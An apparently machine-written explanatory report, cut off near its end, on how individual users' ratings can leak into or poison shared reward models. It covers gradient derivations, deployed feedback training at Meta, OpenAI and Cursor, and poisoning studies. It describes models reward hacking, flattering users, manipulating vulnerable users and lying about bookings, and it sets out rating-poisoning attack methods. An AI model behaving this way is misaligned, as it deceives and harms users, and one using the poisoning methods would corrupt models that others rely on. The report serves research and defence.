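# How individual users' feedback can poison shared reward models, and how to prevent it

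## What is a personalised reward model, and how can one user's rating change another user's?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, such as a chatbot's answers or generated images, by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train the system that produces the responses. In a personalised reward model, the score also depends on the user, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another.

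Few people give enough feedback to train a reward model of their own, so personalised reward models combine parameters specific to each user with parameters that all users share, called shared weights. Each user's feedback can adjust both, which means one user's rating can change what other users receive. Someone can also try to make the model worse for everyone by deliberately submitting false ratings, which security researchers call poisoning.

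### From choices to scores

The modern method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives one training example, made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

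To get from pairs to scores, one has to assume something about how choices depend on scores. The usual assumption is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^r$, where $r$ is the score, gives

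$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, $m$, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

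Training fits the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all pairs. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. Its size, the error term, is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A surprising choice therefore moves the parameters much more than one the model predicted with 95% confidence.

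The scores then train the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective for a language model $\pi$ that starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength $\beta$ discourages the language model from drifting away from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any mistake in the reward model therefore affects responses that nobody rated.

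Two other methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. KTO, introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), doesn't need pairs. It learns from single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up button. Preference tuning is the general name for all these ways of training on people's preferences.

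### What belongs to the user and what everyone shares

A single reward model for all users serves them poorly when their preferences conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the model scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Training a separate model for each user fails because each user provides too little data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that separate models needed about 25 times as much data from a user to match a design that shares parts across users.

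Their method, PReF, is one of two well-known compromises. The other is LoRe, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025). Both build the score for user $u$ from common ingredients in personal proportions. In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the score is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding, the list of numbers by which a pretrained model represents a prompt and a response. The matrix $V$ holds $K$ reward directions, each of which turns an embedding into one partial score, perhaps for something like brevity or formality. The vector $w_u$ contains $K$ weights that set how much each partial score counts for user $u$. Everyone shares $V$, and only $w_u$ is personal. The proportions are lopsided. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and eight directions, which is a typical setting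 in the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues, $V$ has 32,768 entries and each user has eight. (PReF computes its partial scores with a neural network instead of a fixed embedding and a matrix, but the argument below carries over.)

Both methods learn the shared and personal parameters together from the pooled choices of all training users. When a new user arrives, the methods keep the shared parameters fixed and fit only that user's weights, which may require only a handful of choices.

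A second design splits an adjustment to the model's weights into shared and personal parts. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a large model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives user $i$ the adjustment $BW_i$, where $B$ is common to all users and $W_i$ is personal. In the paper's analysis, the data each user must supply to learn $B$ shrinks in proportion to the number of users, but the data needed to learn $W_i$ does not. On summaries of Reddit posts rated by the dataset's five most active annotators, the method correctly predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B, slightly more than the 73.25% for the best earlier method.

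To measure how much the personal parameters contribute, Eldagla and colleagues divided each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and fitted the model to two large collections of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. They found no reliable benefit from the deviations in either. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the shared direction alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model on users who were not in its training data. The method did recover personal tastes that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it can detect some tastes, but it could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones. They also traced part of LoRe's published success to a bug in its released code, which formatted chosen and rejected responses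 differently. When they reran it with the same format for both, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

The evidence from PReF is more favourable. After making 15 choices each, 28 volunteers preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. But the test didn't compare the personalised answers with answers tuned to the average user, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from personalisation. The evidence so far from real users suggests that most of what these models usefully learn is in the shared part, where a false rating also affects the most people.

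### One rating, two gradients

Suppose that user $u$ chooses one response over another, and write $\Delta = e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r)$ for the difference between the two embeddings. The margin is $m = \Delta^{\top} V w_u$ and the loss $\ell$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Since $V$ and $w_u$ both appear in the margin, the loss has a gradient for each:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_u} = -\sigma(-m)\, V^{\top}\Delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V} = -\sigma(-m)\, \Delta\, w_u^{\top}.$$

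Training moves each parameter a small step, of size $\eta$, against its gradient. The change to $w_u$ stays with the user. The change to $V$ enters everybody's score. If another user $v$ faces a pair of responses whose embeddings differ by $\Delta'$, the margin for that user shifts by

$$\eta\; \sigma(-m)\; (\Delta' \cdot \Delta)\; (w_u \cdot w_v).$$

So user $u$'s rating has a larger effect on user $v$ when it differs more from the model's prediction, when the two pairs of responses are more similar, and when the two users' weights are more similar. This can happen even if $v$ has never seen the prompt that $u$ rated.

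Suppose there are two reward directions and $V$ is the 2×2 identity matrix. User $u$ has weights (0.5, 0.5) and picks a response that differs from the alternative by $\Delta$ = (1, 0). The margin is 0.5, so the model gave this choice a probability of about 62%, and the error term is about 0.378. An update to $V$ with step size 0.1 changes its top row from (1, 0) to about (1.019, 0.019). This also changes the margins on the same pair for two other users who rated nothing. For a user with weights (1, 0), the margin rises from 1 to about 1.019. For a user with weights (0, 1), the pair was tied, and now the first response leads by about 0.019.

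Now suppose $u$ picks the other response, against their real preference. The margin for that choice is −0.5, the error term rises to about 0.622, and the margin of the user with weights (1, 0) drops from 1 to about 0.969. The false rating moves the shared matrix 1.65 times as far as the honest one would have. In general the ratio is $e^m$, where $m$ is the margin of the honest choice, so for a pair with a margin of 2 it is above seven. The ratio grows with the margin because the loss makes larger corrections where the prediction was more wrong. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's gradient also gives more weight to a pair the more wrongly the model had ordered it.

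The example exaggerates the effect. In practice, a training run averages over thousands of ratings, so each one has a tiny share. The personal weights also reduce the effect, because as $w_u$ adapts to a user's ratings, the error shrinks and leaves less for $V$ to correct. The method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) first adapts the personal weights to some of a user's choices, then updates the shared part according to the errors that remain on the user's other choices. It gives extra influence to users whose errors stay high, so that unusual tastes are not averaged away. A user who sends false ratings that no set of personal weights can fit would presumably receive the same extra influence.

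The model's design also affects which users a rating influences. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the product $w_u \cdot w_v$ can never be negative. On the same pair of responses, a rating therefore shifts the model's predicted preference for every other user in the same direction or not at all. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so a rating can shift the predicted preference for a user with opposite tastes in the opposite direction.

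In models with an explicit average, one user's rating can also affect other users through that average. The average $\bar{w}$ is part of every user's weights, so it receives the same gradient as $w_u$. In the example, one honest rating would raise the first entry of $\bar{w}$ by about 0.038. This would raise everyone's margin on that pair, with twice the effect that the rating had through $V$ on the user with weights (1, 0). New users are the most exposed because, until they rate something, their scores depend entirely on what the model learned from other people.

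Shared LoRA behaves the same way. If $G$ is the gradient for user $i$'s full weight matrix, the chain rule gives $B^{\top}G$ for the personal matrix $W_i$ and $GW_i^{\top}$ for the common matrix $B$.

### How feedback gets back into the shared weights

One user's rating can change another user's reward model only when the provider updates the shared part with new feedback. Providers do this in two main ways.

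In the more familiar route, central pooling, the provider collects ratings on its own servers and periodically retrains the shared model. The InstructGPT paper describes a cycle that developers can repeat, in which they use new comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new language model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a method for image generation, applies the idea to a personalised model. It fits each user's weights with the shared evaluator fixed, then updates the evaluator's scoring layers with the weights fixed, and repeats.

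The other route is federated learning, in which each user's device computes a change to the shared weights from the ratings stored on it, and a server averages the changes from many devices. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two systems that learn preferences this way, PluralLLM and APPA. Liu and colleagues point to FedSA-LoRA, a related scheme that shares one of LoRA's two matrices and keeps the other specific to each participant. A federated server receives only the computed changes, whereas a provider that pools ratings centrally can inspect every rating and computes the gradients itself.

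### Leakage, poisoning and three kinds of attacker

Leakage here means the influence of one user's feedback on what other users receive, not the disclosure of private data. Most leakage comes from honest feedback and is welcome, because it is how such systems learn. For example, the 2.9 points that Eldagla and colleagues measured on unfamiliar users came entirely from other people's choices. Poisoning means supplying false or strategic feedback to change the model. A vendor who marks down every answer that recommends a competitor, whatever its quality, is poisoning the model. The same ratings would be honest feedback from a customer who disliked those answers.

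Both ratings produce the same gradient, and a single rating isn't enough to tell them apart. Disagreement alone is poor evidence of bad faith. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions, yet they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Attackers differ in how much of the gradient they control. A lone user with one account and ordinary software can choose only what to ask and how to rate. Since the error term never exceeds one, a single rating can change $V$ by at most $\eta\,\|\Delta\|\,\|w_u\|$. Whether submitting more ratings increases the user's influence depends on the loss. LoRe averages the loss within each user before adding users together, so an account with 1,000 ratings carries no more weight than an account with ten. PReF weights all ratings equally, so the first account carries a hundred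 times as much weight as the second.

A coordinated group gets around LoRe's averaging because each additional account adds a full share of influence. The group may be real people who have agreed on how to rate, or fake accounts that one party controls, which the security literature calls Sybils.

A compromised client, which exists only in the federated setting, is a participating device whose software the attacker controls. The attacker does not need to rate anything, because the device can send the server any matrix in place of an honestly computed gradient. The bound on a single rating does not apply to this matrix, so its effect is limited only if the server enforces a limit.

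## Do deployed assistants train shared models on their users' ratings?

Meta, OpenAI and the company behind the coding tool Cursor have all described training a shared model on signals from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings, emoji reactions and accepted code. Several other providers have terms that allow this but don't show whether it happens. None of the published accounts describes user-specific weights, so they are evidence only about the shared part of a personalised reward model.

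A feedback button alone doesn't show that a company trains on users' ratings, since it may only use them to monitor quality. Outsiders can't tell which unless the people who built the system explain it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 generative AI products that ask users for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, and found no official standards for designing feedback tools.

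### Love reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who worked on the Meta AI chatbot, give the most detailed explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The chatbot's users can press and hold a response to attach a heart emoji, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose this signal partly because it was slightly better than thumbs-up ratings at predicting which new users would still be active in their second week.

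They built a dataset of a million conversations and oversampled those with a love reaction, which are rare, so that they made up 100,000 of the total. Each reaction therefore counted about a hundred times as much as in a random sample of traffic. On this dataset they trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a love reaction. The model learns from a yes or no for each response, rather than from pairs of responses like the Bradley–Terry models described earlier. In a side experiment on a public dataset, training without pairs lowered accuracy at picking the preferred response by only about 3%.

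Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, balanced the love model. Both were trained on annotators' paired comparisons. In every run helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the safety model didn't score the responses that the love model rewarded. It could only push the assistant in a safer direction by scoring its responses to other prompts.

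People seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, even when it was right to refuse, so the love model gave lower scores to valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They decided against major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. That is a reasonable way to handle users who reward dangerous advice, but it would do little against a vendor's campaign to promote a product, because praising a product breaks no safety rule.

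The team then tested all three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The rate of love reactions was 9.7% higher at the lower weight and 28% higher at the higher weight than with the version that ignored love reactions. The first figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The responses also became more cheerful.

The higher weight also produced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, where the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking to it. Users attach a heart to only one message in a thousand,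 but training on those hearts changed how the model talked to everyone in the test group. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 at the lower weight and 1.28 at the higher one, while safety violations on test prompts rose from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7%, respectively.

Another team at Meta gave ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from trained annotators. They also trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation, but judged these unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip it after a useful clarifying question. The team used the predictions only to help rank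 candidate responses and trained on the best ones, so ratings still affected the shared weights, though less strongly.

A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In live tests, a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning sign. Their published sampling rules limit any one character to 3% of the training conversations, but include no limit for any one user.

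### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

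That was an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. But training on ratings was not limited to this update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to shape its models' behaviour, and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

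Several checks failed to stop the release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on that result. The metrics in such tests include thumbs ratings, so the test, like the training signal, favoured a model that had learned to please raters.

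By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This discarded the whole update, so OpenAI didn't need to work out which ratings had caused the harm.

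OpenAI's account describes no attacker. The ratings came from people using the product normally, so this was leakage without poisoning.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

The change to GPT-4o was easy to see because it affected every kind of conversation. Training on feedback can also produce behaviour that only a few users see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with simulated users played by other language models, which also rated the conversations. They then used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

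When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged some users to take drugs and told others it had booked a table when the booking system had failed.

More worryingly, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest gave sensible feedback. In these therapy-like conversations, the model was given a short memory of each user, including character traits. It learned to recognise the 2% and behaved well with everyone else. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper with a colleague and a wife. The model sympathised with the one whose memory described him as independent, and offered to look for the causes of his anger. It told the other, whose memory described him as gullible, that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

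The other 98% of users didn't outvote them because the model could distinguish between users, and nearly all the feedback from those with the gullible profile rewarded harmful answers. If the model had had to answer everyone alike, the majority's ratings would have prevailed. The risk depends on the share of bad feedback within a recognisable kind of conversation, which can be close to 100% even when the overall share is tiny. This fits the gradient in the previous section, where a rating has most effect on responses similar to the one rated. Pooling feedback from all users dilutes bad ratings only where honest users rate similar conversations.

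The findings of Williams and colleagues have two implications for shared models, though they tested neither. An honest user whose profile resembles those of the 2% would presumably get the same treatment, even if that user had never rewarded it. A small group of attackers might succeed despite being outnumbered by honest users overall, if they concentrated on a subject that few other people rate.

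The usual safeguards didn't work well. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on feedback from a group in which 2% of users were susceptible scored no worse than the original.

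The users were simulated, the model was small, and the memory made the two groups easy to tell apart. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could also learn from subtler cues, though it sometimes separated the groups less reliably. The researchers mention malicious feedback only as one possible reason users might reward bad behaviour.

### Coding tools that learn from accepted code

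Coding assistants can collect feedback without asking for it, because programmers accept or reject suggestions as they work. Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trained it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

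$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning user responses into rewards and releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

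Composer also exploited flaws in its reward. The team at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The team fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

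Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since a trick that passes a simulated test is less likely to satisfy people with work to do. That is persuasive when users are honest, but a user who wants the model to get worse has no reason to complain when it does. Cursor still has some protection because each update uses a very large amount of data and the company runs automated tests before releasing a new version of Composer. The tests should catch a general loss of ability, but a change confined to one unusual library or type of project would be harder to notice, and five hours leaves little time to look for it.

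GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has also reported training its Copilot models on Microsoft employees' interactions, after which programmers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. Employees are a much safer source than the public because the company knows who they are. In 2026 GitHub extended the programme to individual subscribers, whose interactions it would train on from 24 April unless they opted out. The data it may use includes code they accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The change didn't apply to business and enterprise customers.

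### What the terms of use permit

For most assistants, the public evidence is a privacy policy, which states what a company may do but doesn't confirm that the company does it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows individual users to opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they later rate a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The company excludes business customers' data from training by default.

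Anthropic has a similar exception. In *Is my data used for model training?*, it says that when someone using a consumer version of Claude clicks a thumbs button, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Its rules for commercial products also allow training on rated conversations. In *What happens when you send feedback*, Google promises not to train its foundation models directly on what people put into Gemini Notebook, its research tool, unless they give feedback. It doesn't train on Workspace customers' data even when they rate a response.

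These policies leave out the details that matter most for poisoning: whether ratings train a reward model, how much weight the ratings receive, and how much any one account can contribute.

Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it. This protects users' privacy but could make poisoning harder to prevent. Unless the company limits each account's ratings beforehand or keeps some other way to group ratings by user, its researchers can't tell whether a thousand similar ratings came from a thousand people or from one.

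### Has anyone poisoned an assistant through its ratings?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously poisoning a deployed assistant through user ratings. Han and colleagues say that users' feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they don't report an attack that changed Meta's model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Companies rarely publish how they use ratings, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary shift in what users want. OpenAI took about two days to recognise a change that affected ChatGPT users generally and that nobody was trying to hide. For now, the direct evidence that a malicious rater can change a shared model comes from experiments.

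## Can one user with only a prompt box and a rating button change the model for everyone?

A single user could change the model in a laboratory test, but the change showed up far more in multiple-choice questions than in what the model wrote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chatbot user who could only send prompts and rate the replies. Training on this user's ratings made a small language model favour false statements over true ones and write insecure code. But the model seldom repeated the false statements when asked an ordinary question.

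The first version of the paper used multiple-choice tests and a single training method, KTO. A revised version, for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added open-ended questions and a second training method, DPO. Most of the weak results come from these additions.

### What the attacker controls

In most earlier experiments on poisoning preference data, the attacker could both write and label the responses. Here the attacker can only choose the prompts and give the model's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The operator then trains the shared model on these ratings along with everyone else's.

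Hilel and colleagues give three reasons why people had thought it safe to let users prompt a model and rate its responses. Other users' ratings should outweigh one person's. Users can't dictate the text they rate. And researchers often describe preference tuning as shallow, meaning it changes a model's tone, style and how readily it refuses requests, but not its factual knowledge.

The attacker gets around the second obstacle by using prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one. The attacker rewards the false statement whenever it appears and can also mark down the true one. Since the model wrote both, the ratings look like any other feedback on its output. Some real users reward bad answers without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation where a user praised a chatbot for harmful answers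 it gave after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its safety training.

The first step also works on a much stronger model. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report on their conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* that such prompts drew the false statement from Zephyr-7B, the model they trained, 68% of the time, and from OpenAI's GPT-5 43% of the time. They couldn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they couldn't test the second step on it.

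### How a reward on an odd prompt reaches ordinary ones

KTO, the method from Ethayarajh and colleagues that learns from single ratings, compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The implied reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely training has made that response. If $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, the loss for one rating is $1 - \sigma\big(f\beta(r - z_0)\big)$. The baseline $z_0$ measures the model's overall drift from the frozen copy, and training treats it as a constant. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient then changes the parameters by

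$$\Delta\theta = \eta f \beta s\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad s = \sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \quad z = r - z_0.$$

So a thumbs-up raises the probability of the rated text and a thumbs-down lowers it. The factor $s$ is largest, at one quarter, when $z$ is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO copes well with mislabelled data because $s$ shrinks as the implied reward becomes extreme. This helps little here because the model and its copy are identical when training starts, so every response, true or false, has an implied reward of zero. The factor also shrinks slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the study, and the baseline at zero, a response that has become 22,000 times as likely still has an $s$ of about 0.20.

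The same gradient explains why the attacker wants even odds. Suppose the attacker's prompt has only two possible replies, and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. A derivation in the KTO paper implies that a thumbs-up on the false reply shifts the log-odds between the two in proportion to $1-p$, so the shift is small when the model already gives that reply nearly every time. But the attacker can only reward the false reply when it appears, which happens with probability $p$, so the average shift per prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Marking down the true reply adds the same amount on average. The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. At Zephyr's 68%, it is about 0.22.

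All this concerns the attacker's own prompt, $x_a$, which nobody else would type. The effect spreads because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. To a first approximation, rewarding the false statement $y_f$ after $x_a$ changes its log-probability after an ordinary question $x_q$ by

$$\eta \beta s\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_f \mid x_a) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_f \mid x_q).$$

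This is the same kind of overlap that lets one user's rating move another user's margin in a reward model. Two prompts about the same subject, followed by the same statement, are likely to have similar gradients. One variant of the attack makes them more similar by including the ordinary question in the attacker's prompt. The mathematics does not guarantee a large overlap, however, so only an experiment can show how far the false statement spreads.

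### Choosing a false statement

The main experiment fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, with LoRA on 2,000 rated responses. The attacker supplied 200 of them. The other 1,800 stood in for ordinary users' feedback and came from the dataset described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 produced the ratings in that dataset, so the study contains no feedback from actual users.

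To test whether a model could learn entirely new information, Hilel and colleagues invented two animals, one of them called a wag, that supposedly live in the African jungle. After training, they showed the model a true statement and a false one, and counted the attack as successful if the model gave the false one a higher probability. This happened 5% of the time before training, 51% after the basic attack, and 65% after the variant that included the ordinary question. An attacker who could write responses directly into the training data reached 97%.

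The team then tried four false headlines, about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. The success rate rose from 34% to 80.7% according to the revised paper, or 86.7% according to the poster. Hilel and colleagues attribute the high starting rate to the small model's tendency to get facts wrong. They ran the training 60 times for each combination of headline and data mixture, so a lucky run can't explain the increase.

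In both experiments the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60%. An operator who checked only standard benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

Adding ordinary feedback didn't cancel the attack. In the revised paper, the success rate on false news is still 73% with 100 ordinary examples for every poisoned one. That ratio is uncertain, because the first version gives the same 73% for a mixture of 10,000 ordinary examples and apparently 1,000 poisoned ones, which would be ten to one.

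Either way, the ordinary examples were a weak test of the attack, because they covered unrelated subjects and so didn't contradict the attacker's feedback. The model's developers had also already trained it on this data, using DPO on UltraFeedback, as *Zephyr* (2023) explains. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when ratings of two answers to the same prompt conflict, KTO's update favours the answer that the majority prefers, provided that it gives praise and criticism equal weight. Honest users who rated answers about the Federal Reserve might therefore have protected the model, but the study didn't include any.

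The multiple-choice score records which of two statements the model assigns a higher probability, even if it would be very unlikely to write either. If the probability of the false statement rises from 0.01% to 0.2% while the true one stays at 0.1%, the attack counts as a success, though hardly any user would see the falsehood. The paper's sample test question also takes its false statement from a file used for both training and testing, so part of the score may reflect recognition of particular sentences rather than a new belief about wags.

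### Writing a false statement

Open-ended questions are closer to what users experience. For these, the researchers asked the trained model something like "What is a wag?" without offering any options, and had GPT-4o judge the answer. The judge gave one score for repeating the false claim and another for subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative slant, each from 0 to 1. The combined score was

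$$0.7 \times \text{explicit} + 0.3 \times \text{subtle},$$

and an answer counted as poisoned from 0.4 upwards. Subtle influence alone can contribute no more than 0.3, so the test would miss a model that had merely become gloomier about Apple.

By this measure, the invented facts and false news didn't carry over to open-ended answers at ordinary volumes of data. Even when the attacker's ratings poisoned half of 10,000 training examples, the success rate reached only 16%. The poster gives 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, both with a large amount of training data.

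The two kinds of test also used different training settings. For the multiple-choice tests, Hilel and colleagues trained the models on the data once, with a learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) of $10^{-4}$. For the open-ended tests, they lowered the rate to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and went through the data three times, because otherwise the model could collapse. The KTO paper recommends starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for a model of about this size, including with LoRA, so the headline multiple-choice results used 20 times the recommended rate. Hilel and colleagues call their value common for LoRA, but an operator who tuned a popular assistant more cautiously might see a smaller effect.

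Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded code that connects to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, a flaw that lets someone on the network intercept the traffic. After training, 60% of the model's open-ended answers contained insecure code. In the first version's multiple-choice test, the model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time, up from 0–3%. That run was more heavily poisoned than the main experiment, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000.

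The paper doesn't isolate why the code carried over when the facts didn't, but the tasks differ in a way that probably matters. The safe and unsafe versions of a program that contacts a website are nearly the same. The attacker only has to change one setting, and both versions presumably appear many times in the model's training data. By contrast, to say that a wag is an animal, the model has to write a different answer from the one it would normally begin. If this explanation is right, the most exposed behaviours are small choices between familiar options, such as which software library to use or which brand to mention first, and a check for false facts wouldn't catch changes to them.

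### Does the attack work with DPO?

The revised *LLM Hypnosis* states in its abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and concludes that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the training method. The numbers are less convincing. Hilel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable, but they report figures of 11% and 5% without making clear whether these are success rates or increases. If 5% is a success rate, it is no better than the untrained model's score on the invented animals. Either way, the effects are much smaller than with KTO.

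An independent test of DPO in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. The attacker in this test was stronger than a chatbot user because it supplied the training data and wrote both responses in each poisoned pair. It poisoned one in ten training pairs, aiming to make the model criticise AI whenever the subject came up, even if nobody had asked for its opinion.

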